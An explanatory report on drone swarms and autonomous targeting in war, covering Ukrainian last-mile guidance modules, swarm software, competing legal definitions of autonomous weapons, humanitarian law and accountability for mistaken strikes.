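# Drone swarms and autonomous targeting in war: deployed systems, documented errors and who answers for them

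## Autonomy, targeting and accountability: the terms explained

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. In the most familiar arrangement, a pilot watches its video, steers it by radio and chooses what it strikes. Armed forces now hand parts of that work to software, which may guide the drone through its last seconds of flight, compare shapes in a camera image with stored profiles of military vehicles, or sift surveillance data and propose targets to an officer. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines have for decades struck targets that no person picked out individually. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries have mostly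 aimed such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under human supervision, and are now loosening those limits.

News coverage tends to use "AI drones" or "killer robots" for four different things. A drone with terminal guidance flies the last stretch by itself towards a target that a person has marked. A drone swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks and adjust to one another without a pilot for each; drones launched together on preset courses are not a swarm. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Targeting software, also known as a decision-support system, gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The categories can overlap, since the drones in a swarm may attack only targets that a person has marked or may select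 targets on their own.

### The steps of a strike

Armies break a strike into stages. Against targets that appear at short notice, NATO forces use seven: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, discusses this sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A shorter list of five is enough to follow who did what: find, identify, decide, attack and assess.

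In an invented example, an army believes that its enemy moves artillery shells at night along a country road in ordinary commercial trucks. An analyst can *find* a truck by watching video from a surveillance drone, or a detection program can mark every vehicle that passes. Software does this step well enough alone, and a wrong mark doesn't harm anyone yet.

To *identify* the truck, someone has to establish that it carries shells and not furniture. A program can match the truck's outline and heat to a stored profile, but that only shows what kind of vehicle it is. The cargo can't be seen from above, so an analyst would look for other evidence, such as the truck having just left an ammunition depot.

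The next step is to *decide*. An officer considers whether this truck is a lawful target, who else is on the road and whether the shells are worth the risk to them. When software replaces the officer, nobody considers this particular truck. A person has made an earlier, more general decision by ordering an attack on anything that fits the profile, and a match sets off the weapon. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch is always a person's, although some proponents describe these weapons as making a "decision".

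To *attack*, a pilot or terminal guidance steers the drone into the truck. To *assess* the result, someone studies images of the wreck to find out what burned and who was hurt. A program can compare images from before and after the strike. But a one-way drone destroys its own camera on impact, so assessment needs a second drone or a person on the ground. Without either, the army may never learn if the truck was actually a furniture van.

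Even when the weapon does everything after launch, people choose the category of target, build its profile and set how close a match must be before the weapon attacks, as Sari notes. In the truck example, a stricter threshold would spare more furniture vans but let more shells through.

Sari's example of a weapon in service is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a one-way weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. Its designers and operators decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, and the weapon then selects the particular radar on its own. This works tolerably because a radar can be identified by its signal and few civilian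 objects emit anything similar, but a truck full of shells has no such signature.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role in this sequence. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks the truck only after someone has approved that truck as a target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects the truck and attacks it unless a supervisor steps in. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the weapon after launch, or nobody could react in time.

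The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurry. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), describes a sentry gun that fires on anything moving inside a set area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets on its own once running, although its commander can switch it off, which could be seen as being on the loop. It adds that humans are far less able to monitor and react than fast defensive systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. Usage also varies. The same entry classes a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected as on the loop, while most military writers would call it semi-autonomous. The terms are useful shorthand, but they leave out how many seconds the supervisor had to act and what the supervisor could see, which matter more when something goes wrong.

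### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US definition is the most widely copied. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone sent to attack four trucks that an operator has designated behind a barn is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any truck of that make is autonomous.

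Some homing missiles are hard to classify under this distinction because they lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is steering them. The Department of Defense still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends on both how the missile works and how crews use it.

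The ICRC's definition uses nearly the same words, "select and engage without human intervention", but also describes the mechanism. After activation, sensor data (heat, shape, weight, movement, radio signals) triggers the use of force when it fits a generalized target profile, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles. It excludes decision-support software and weapons that only lock on to a target defined beforehand.

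The third definition comes from the arms talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Its expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the report describes a *lethal* autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target with no help from its operator, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Delegates had argued for two years over the word "identify", which the group dropped in May 2025 and restored that December. Before the adoption, the chair explained how to read the text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. The chair said the definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of the purpose of its design. A system falls outside the definition if the attackers have themselves determined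 the group of targets, but inside it if the machine picks targets from within a class. The American and UN texts agree on this last point.

The word "lethal" excludes fewer weapons than it seems to. Lundgren and Wood object that many weapons built to destroy equipment can also kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile lands on houses.

If the army buries an anti-vehicle mine in the road instead of sending a drone, the weight of a passing truck sets it off, and nobody chooses which truck. The ICRC considers this an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. The Pentagon's directive exempts mines, although its definition would fit them well enough. The UN text leaves room for dispute over whether a pressure fuse "identifies" anything.

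A stricter definition can exclude far more than mines. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The Harpy is not autonomous by that standard either. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political aim behind the wording, which the ministry has since softened. A government's statement that it has no autonomous weapons means little unless readers know which definition it is using.

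The American, Red Cross and UN definitions all leave out terminal guidance towards a target that a person selected, and software that only proposes targets. Armies use both heavily, but a treaty based on any of these definitions would cover neither.

### Why jamming put decisions on board

The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam each other's drones, which has given both a practical reason to automate them. The pilot of a small attack drone depends on two radio links, one that carries video back and one that carries commands out, and a jammer blocks both with radio noise. The links are weakest during the final dive on a vehicle, when the pilot most needs them. The drone drops low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and comes close to any jammer the vehicle carries. Armies can get around this by connecting the pilot to the drone with a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, or by giving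 the drone enough software to finish the attack without the pilot.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington research institute's study of the Ukrainian side, covers events up to December 2024. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two. These figures are consistent, since at a success rate of 10 to 20 percent, one hit takes five to ten attempts on average. But the study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, so the size of the improvement is best treated as approximate.

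CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions at that time, and that few systems found, selected and engaged targets entirely by themselves. If the pilot can mark the truck before jamming cuts the link, terminal guidance is enough to complete the attack. If the link fails earlier, the drone is useless unless its software can also select a target, and this creates the pressure towards full autonomy. Losing the link also weakens human supervision, because the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

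### Three rules of humanitarian law

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every strike. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

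The truck is a hard case under the first rule. Unlike a tank, which is always a military objective by nature, a commercial truck becomes one by use, only while it carries shells, and may be a civilian object again an hour later. The ICRC warns that an autonomous weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Lawyers disagree about how the duty to verify works when no person picks the target. The ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activating the weapon. The user has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will comply with the law. The ICRC therefore calls for tight limits on target types, area and duration. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, replies that verification concerns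 the specific object, and before activation there is no detected object to examine. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help determine whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari concludes that part of the checking must happen on the weapon. If the law reserved every such determination to people, Sari argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

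Sari has the stronger argument about where the checking physically takes place, but it changes little for the truck. Sari would let the machine take over a task only if the operator can predict how the machine will perform it, and nobody can predict whether a camera will tell shells from furniture. Both sides would also leave the duty with people.

### Five kinds of accountability

Suppose the drone burned a truck with a family inside. At least five different processes could follow, each with its own test.

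*Criminal* accountability falls on individuals. A prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a crime with the required state of mind, and an honest mistake about the truck usually does not meet that test. A commander can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish, which is called command responsibility. A machine has no state of mind to prove, which raises the worry of a responsibility gap, where a harm calls for blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

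*Disciplinary* accountability is internal to the armed forces. They may demote or discharge an operator who skipped a required check, even if the operator committed no war crime.

*State* responsibility does not require a guilty individual. If the strike broke international law, the state whose forces carried it out is responsible for it and must repair the harm, whether the fault lay with a pilot, an officer or a program.

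*Civil* accountability means a lawsuit for compensation. Surviving relatives might sue the state or the company that built the drone, and would have to find a court willing to hear the case.

*Political* accountability does not require a court. Ministers and generals answer to parliaments, voters and the press, and may lose their posts over a lawful strike, provided the public learns of it.

Diplomats have written far more about some forms of accountability than others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's December 2025 draft, contains a provision that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It would also require states to ensure individual accountability and keep internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. It has no provision on victims' lawsuits or manufacturers' liability.

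## Drones that follow a target chosen by a person

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian crews usually call last-mile targeting, takes over only after a person has chosen the target. Most drones that carry it are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters armed with explosives that a pilot flies through a live video feed and crashes into a vehicle or position.

### From the mark to the impact

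The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test flight in western Ukraine. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian software company, had installed its Underdog guidance module on an unarmed quadcopter and sent an SUV along farm roads as the target. The pilot placed a square cursor over the SUV, selected "pixel lock" and let go of the controls. The drone dived at the moving car by itself until the pilot took back control just short of the windshield. Over half an hour, the driver could not lose the drone by turning.

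CSIS saw a similar demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes a module called TFL-1. One algorithm follows the marked object from frame to frame while a second flies the drone. A neural network updates the object's outline as it turns. The pilot can intervene while the radio link holds. VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, lets the pilot nudge the diving drone towards a weaker part of a tank. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot.

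In 2025, a Ukrainian crew compared a drone's video with a map, agreed on a warehouse near the occupied village of Borysivka where they believed a Russian drone team was sheltering, and released the drone. The drone lost its link on the way down and hit an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact, but the Times could not say whether anyone was hurt.

Manufacturers have been lengthening the part of the flight that the software handles. In November 2025 RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that TFL-1 handled the last 400 to 500 metres. By July 2026 the operator of a newer drone with the module, the Kolibri 10 Advance, could mark a vehicle from 1,000 metres, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). For Underdog, the distance rose from 400 metres to 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, the top airspeed The New York Times gives for small multicopters, a drone covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds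 but needs more than a minute for 2,000, long enough for a truck to leave an empty road and enter a village street.

### Following an object and recognising a type

Some guidance software follows a marked object without identifying what it is. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, explains that basic systems track contrast, a patch of the picture that stands out from its surroundings, and need no training on images. More advanced systems are trained to classify types of object, which helps them keep a lock when the scene is cluttered or the target is partly hidden.

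A pure contrast tracker cannot tell a tank from an ambulance, so the pilot alone decides what to hit by marking it. During the NORDA test, the camera swung past the van where the pilot was sitting, and the screen briefly showed the van as available for pixel lock. The pilot steered away.

CSIS reports that a recognition module from the Ukrainian company ZIR detects objects from a kilometre away and sorts them into types that include tanks, infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. These labels add information, but a correct "minivan" label doesn't show whether the passengers are soldiers or children.

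Software can also recognise possible targets and leave the choice to the pilot. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot then picks one or none. The same software could send its result directly to the flight controls without waiting for the pilot to choose, and some companies want that. One of them, The Fourth Law, has a five-step plan towards full autonomy, in which terminal guidance is the first step and automatic targeting is the third.

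### The systems in service

VGI-9, TFL-1, Underdog and ZIR are modules that fit onto other manufacturers' drones. NORDA's software was already being used in combat in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported deliveries of TFL-1 to combat brigades in 2025. Auterion, a US-German software firm, makes a comparable module, Skynode S, for the Shrike FPV drone. The company told Janes that the operator designates a target and the drone flies itself into it.

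The technique has since moved to larger aircraft. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), the military journalist David Axe dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to 2026, when they began hitting Russian supply convoys. The Hornet, one of these middle-strike drones, also comes from a Schmidt company and has a range of more than 100 kilometres.

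Kostiuk and colleagues name the Lancet, a loitering munition with automatic guidance, as a Russian example. The Times reports that Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, has found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones. Russian Molniya drones reportedly choose targets on board, which would make them a different kind of weapon. None of these accounts includes a Russian hit rate or production total, so the evidence of large-scale use is much stronger for Ukraine.

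According to Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, Russia also got around jamming by putting fibre-optic cables on its drones, and these worked far better than AI targeting (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, summer 2025). Ukraine then bought cables in bulk too. Its military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, by the Defence Ministry's count (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total*, 2026). With a cable, the pilot can keep watching the target, and can still turn the drone away, until impact.

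### Hit rates, with and without guidance

| Date | Reported result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 30–50% for manually flown drones, after a decline | Unnamed Ukrainian official speaking to Reuters (GZERO Media) |
| March 2025 | 10–20% without guidance, 70–80% with it | Interviews with Ukrainian units and companies (CSIS) |
| 2025 | "Over 70-percent" direct hits for Bumblebee | Sales pamphlet (The New York Times) |
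| September 2025 | TFL-1 makes strikes 2–4 times as effective | Manufacturer's chief executive (UNITED24 Media) |
| November 2025 | First 10 launches with TFL-1 all hit | Test data from a trial with a frontline unit (RBC-Ukraine) |

The gain depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS's interviewees said that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is about 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots achieve. CSIS puts the overall gain at three to four times, which fits only the low end of its own ranges. Going from 20 to 70 percent is a gain of 3.5 times, and going from 10 to 80 percent is a gain of eight times.

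Ten hits out of ten is weak evidence of a near-perfect hit rate, because a system with a true rate of 74 percent would produce such a run about one time in twenty. "Hit" is also a loose term, since crews told CSIS they expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a chosen point on the vehicle.

Soldiers quoted in the Euromaidan Press article were less impressed than the manufacturers. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful against targets that were already burning. Another pilot called it "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on rough ground. Interest in the technology had already collapsed once, between March and June 2024, after a company sold cheap kits without training.

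Axe argues that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. The convoy strikes of 2026 make real progress likely, but they don't establish a hit rate. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, puts the success rate of AI-assisted interceptor drones at up to 95 percent. But interceptors chase other aircraft, usually against open sky, where a target is much easier to pick out than on a road.

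None of these figures counts strikes on the wrong object.

### What it costs and how many there are

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs $50 to $100. An official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, estimated in the summer of 2025 that simple AI targeting cost about $150 per drone. A complete Vyriy drone with the company's TFL-1 module listed at about $448 that September, DroneXL reports, and the module alone sold for around $70 that autumn. The Fourth Law says its system adds 10 percent to the price of a drone, but at those prices it adds closer to 19 percent. If the module doubles the number of hits, the cost of each hit still falls by about 40 percent.

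A longer range need not cost much more. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a drone in the $500 class that reportedly struck Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. The Hornet costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

Auterion's modules look far more expensive. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reports that in 2025 the company's chief executive promised Ukraine 33,000 of them by the end of the year. Euromaidan Press' *FT: 33,000 AI strike kits* puts the Pentagon contract behind them at $50 million, or about $1,500 per module, although the contract may cover more than hardware.

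The number of these drones has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. By July 2026, factories were fitting TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month, according to trade reporting that DroneXL cites.

Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two merging companies' products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones. This figure is the newest and the hardest to interpret, because it combines autonomy modules with ordinary and thermal cameras, which don't steer the drones. More than 70 Ukrainian units use the autonomy systems.

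DroneXL describes last-mile targeting as standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. Two months later, the Times found that drones flown entirely by people were "far more abundant" and caused most battlefield wounds. The delivery figures support the Times's account, because Ukraine was already making more than 1.5 million FPV drones a year in 2024.

### Weapons that home on radar

The sophistication of a weapon's software is a poor guide to who selected the target. TFL-1 runs more sophisticated software than the Harpy, an Israeli radar-homing munition that is decades older, but the Harpy is much more autonomous in one respect. If three hostile radars are transmitting in its search area, the Harpy selects which one to attack, without a camera or a neural network. TFL-1 leaves that choice to the pilot.

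The older weapon, the Harpy, also has an easier targeting task, because radar signals are so distinctive that if it switches from one emitter to another, it will probably still hit an air-defence radar. A drone that switches from one truck to another could hit a civilian vehicle.

### The marked truck and the bus

Suppose a pilot correctly identifies an army truck full of shells and marks it from 1,000 metres. Jamming then cuts the pilot's link to the drone. The truck passes behind a bus, and when the view clears, the drone dives on a different truck and destroys it. This raises the question of who selected the second truck as a target.

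The pilot selected the first truck and may never have seen the second. The pilot accepted this risk by attacking on a busy road, which matters a great deal for blame, but accepting a risk is different from choosing a target. A rifleman who fires down a crowded street, for example, has not chosen the bystander he hits, even though he chose to fire there.

The rest of the answer depends on what the software did while the bus blocked the view. CSIS's accounts of VGI-9 and TFL-1 do not cover a moment when something blocks the view of the target. NORDA's test did not include one either, as the Times points out. The SUV was in constant view, with no traffic or parked cars around it.

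The program may have estimated where the marked truck would reappear and misidentified the second truck as the first. If so, it was still tracking the target the pilot chose, but made an error. Alternatively, it may have stored the type of the marked object, searched for anything of that type and attacked the first match. In that case, the pilot's mark had become a target profile, and the program selected the target from the objects that fit it.

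If both trucks were in plain view when the bus moved away, the first program, working properly, would return to the marked truck, while the second could attack either. The first drone was therefore a semi-autonomous weapon that malfunctioned, while the second, regardless of how its maker describes it, was an autonomous weapon for the last few seconds of its flight.

The official definitions fit this case awkwardly. The Pentagon's definition depends on what a weapon is *meant* to engage, so a drone designed to follow one truck remains semi-autonomous even when it strays to another target. For missiles that lock on after launch, the Pentagon's condition is that the view is likely to contain only the selected target. If that condition also applied to drones, a drone following a truck along an otherwise empty road would meet it, but not if a bus and a second truck were also on the road. Under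 the UN chair's reading, a drone that can pick a substitute from a class falls within the definition even if its makers never intended it to do so.

Ukraine's own rules seem to prohibit a drone from switching to a target its pilot did not mark. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. A pilot cannot verify a target after jamming cuts the link, so a jammed drone can meet this requirement only if the pilot's earlier mark counts as verification, and that mark applies only to the vehicle the pilot chose.

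A manufacturer could make the drone break off when it loses its target, as the Harpy does when the radar it is homing on goes silent. This would reduce the number of hits, which companies advertise, because trees, smoke and passing vehicles constantly block the drone's view. A strike on the wrong truck after the drone resumes its attack might even be counted as a hit. The pilot can't see the last seconds once the link is lost, so unless a second drone is filming, the crew may not find out that the trucks changed places.

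## Drone swarms

Terminal guidance automates one drone's attack on one marked target, while swarm software decides which drone in a group does what. How a group responds to losing a drone is a better test of whether it is a swarm than its size, although news reports often call any large number of drones a swarm. Suppose an army sends five drones against five trucks, and the defenders shoot down the third drone. The group is a swarm if the software redirects one of the other four to cover the third truck, and a salvo if all four keep to their own routes and that truck survives. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, similarly says that drones swarm when they "autonomously coordinate with one another to accomplish a mission".

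### Mass launches

Russia's nightly attacks on Ukraine rely on Shahed drones, an Iranian design. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, a crew loads each drone's route as a list of coordinates and altitudes before a booster rocket launches it. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million, so Russia can afford to send hundreds at once. Some strategists call this a "rudimentary swarm".

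Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that Shaheds reassign targets after losses or reorganise an attack in flight, as a swarm would. Planners coordinate the attack beforehand. They mix armed drones with decoys and vary the routes and altitudes, so that defenders have too much to track and waste interceptors on drones without warheads. Drones on synchronised timetables can look like a swarm from the ground even if they never exchange a message. Some Russian decoys may relay communications for other drones, which would be a step towards coordination, but relaying a signal is much simpler than dividing up targets.

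Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, is harder to classify, but it was a salvo of partly autonomous drones rather than a swarm. Ukraine had positioned 117 FPV drones deep inside Russia. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence institute, calls the attack "swarm-like" because the drones used machine vision and autopilot software. Those features help each drone fly and aim, but they don't make it respond to the others. Militarnyi credits the result to 18 months of human planning.

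US forces used one-way attack drones in the 2026 war with Iran, but this would count as swarm warfare only with evidence that the drones coordinated in flight.

### What Swarmer's crews and drones each do

The best-documented swarm software in combat comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company. The Wall Street Journal described it in a September 2025 report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. The report's main sources are the company and an unnamed Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times.

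The officer's usual group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, and it often targets Russian trenches. Three people run the mission: a planner, an operator and a navigator. The officer said the same mission would take nine people without the software. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, which coordinate with each other to determine which of them releases its bombs and when.

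*Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises the Journal's report and adds technical detail, lists each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining munitions as factors in that choice. Each bomber holds up to 25 small bombs, and the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed. The operator can abort the mission but can transmit to the group only once a minute, which makes it harder for the enemy to interfere.

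Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the drones can also pass targets to one another, choose a payload that suits the target and film the damage afterwards. The software therefore handles part of the search and much of the attack and assessment, which are three of the five steps of a strike.

The drop from nine people to three does not account for much of the labour. Kupriienko said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that the number was lower in practice. The main limit was physical preparation, because each drone needs its own team.

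### Who picks the target

Accounts of Swarmer's software differ on how the operator orders a strike, the step that matters most for responsibility. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, so a person selects each target. The Journal reports that the operator gives the drones a search zone "and the command to engage when it is spotted". That could mean that the operator waits for a sighting before giving the command, or that the operator gives the command in advance and the drones attack when they spot the target.

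In *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, a 2026 AFP report in Kyiv Post, Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, describes two arrangements. In one, the drones fly to an area on their own and human pilots take over to attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology is not ready to decide "what's a valid target". *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes a similar division: software works out which drone is best placed to continue, given its location, payload and chances of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

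*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports an interview in which Kupriienko imagined a looser arrangement, with ten drones sent into an area to find and strike any tanks or jamming systems there. He said the drones would not decide for themselves what to do, because they would follow priorities that people had set. Under the Pentagon's definition, however, drones told to attack any tank in an area are autonomous weapons. Kupriienko's example doesn't prove that Swarmer's customers have fought this way, but it shows that Fink's assurance describes how the company wants people to use the software, and that a crew could use the same coordination without selecting individual targets.

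### From three drones to 690

The officer typically flew three drones at a time and said that other units had used as many as eight. By September 2025 Swarmer had tested the software with up to 25 and was preparing a test with more than 100. Kupriienko has said that one swarm can include up to 690 drones, but this is a design limit, not a count from an actual flight. Kryzhanivska reported in May 2026 that the company had spent the previous six or seven months working to bring groups of ten or more FPV drones into operational use.

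Communication is one reason growth is slow. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has all the information about every other drone, with no leader and no single point of failure. Every pair of drones therefore has to share information, and *n* drones form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three drones form three pairs, eight form 28, 25 form 300 and 690 form more than 237,000. Broadcasting cuts the traffic because one message can reach many drones, but each drone still has to keep its information about all the others up to date while the enemy jams the radio. The Ukrainian officer told the Journal that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

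The usual group of three drones may not meet Kupriienko's own standard. The group relies on one reconnaissance drone to find targets and map the bombers' route. That drone looks like a single point of failure unless a bomber can take over its job if the Russians shoot it down.

### Counting the missions

Swarmer's mission count rose from more than 70,000 in September 2025 to over 82,000 in October, and passed 100,000 by spring 2026. Fink and Westlake still gave the count as "more than 100,000" in September 2026. All these figures come from the company, which listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026 and has an incentive to report a large total.

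Swarmer's total of 70,000 missions is weak evidence for the number of coordinated attacks. The officer's unit had used the software somewhat more than a hundred times in about a year. At that rate, 70,000 missions would require several hundred units, far more than the 70 or so that use The Fourth Law's autonomy systems. The officer's unit may have used the software unusually little, but more likely Swarmer counts every mission in which its software played some part. Fink and Westlake write only that the software "supported" the missions, and Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines.

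### Routine use or still in testing

The Journal, citing analysts, called the Ukrainian attacks the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Some months later Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's Defense AI Center, told AFP that "drone swarms are currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the armed forces' deputy commander-in-chief, said Ukraine had such projects but not on a large scale, and that mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". An officer of the 412th brigade said soldiers were still waiting.

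Much of the disagreement is over the definition of a swarm. If three drones that divide up an attack count as one, Ukraine has used swarms in combat since at least 2025, and since April 2024 by the company's account. Tollast told the Journal that many people would reserve the word for hundreds of drones that move together and react autonomously, and by that standard no one has used a swarm in Ukraine. Tollast writes in the later RUSI commentary that swarms have not appeared in Ukraine "on any meaningful scale", and prefers to call the current technology "single operator, multi-platform". Kupriienko, who has an interest in claiming success, also says cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

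Scale explains some of the remaining difference between the two accounts. A hundred missions can be routine for one unit and still be a trial for an army that uses more than a million drones a year. Secrecy may also explain some of it, since Tsvok added that there was a lot he could not say. The two accounts are compatible if small coordinated groups fight regularly in some units while the army is still testing anything larger. *Drone Swarms Go to War* goes much too far when it calls swarms "a battlefield staple", since its only evidence is the Journal's report.

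Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the rival company The Fourth Law, told AFP that swarms are "totally overhyped". His company sells autonomy for individual drones, so he isn't neutral, but he makes a fair point that navigation, target selection and attack can all become autonomous in a single drone.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's latest example is group control for cargo flights, described in *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The system is in documented use at the front and saves pilots' time. But the ministry doesn't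 describe drones taking over each other's tasks, so the system fits Tollast's term better than "swarm", which the ministry avoids.

### Israel, the United States and China

Israel was the first to claim it had used a drone swarm in combat. In 2021 its military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza, the Journal reports. The Israeli military doesn't appear to have discussed swarming since, and it declined to comment to the newspaper. Some experts take the silence as a sign of technical trouble, though armed forces also keep quiet about systems that work. The claim is evidence that Israel used a group of drones in combat, but it doesn't establish how far they coordinated, how they divided the work or whether a person approved each target.

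Documented US tests go back about a decade. In 2015 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, according to RUSI. In 2016 three fighter jets released more than 100 small Perdix drones. The Pentagon reported that the drones showed "collective decision-making" and "self-healing", meaning the formation adjusted after losing members. That would pass the test of the lost drone, although nobody was jamming or shooting at the drones as an enemy would.

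Fielding swarms has proved harder than testing them. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to counter China. According to a transcript from Brookings (2025), a Washington research institute, these drones might operate individually or in swarms. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that swarming would probably still require advances in artificial intelligence or communications. The Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, citing The Wall Street Journal.

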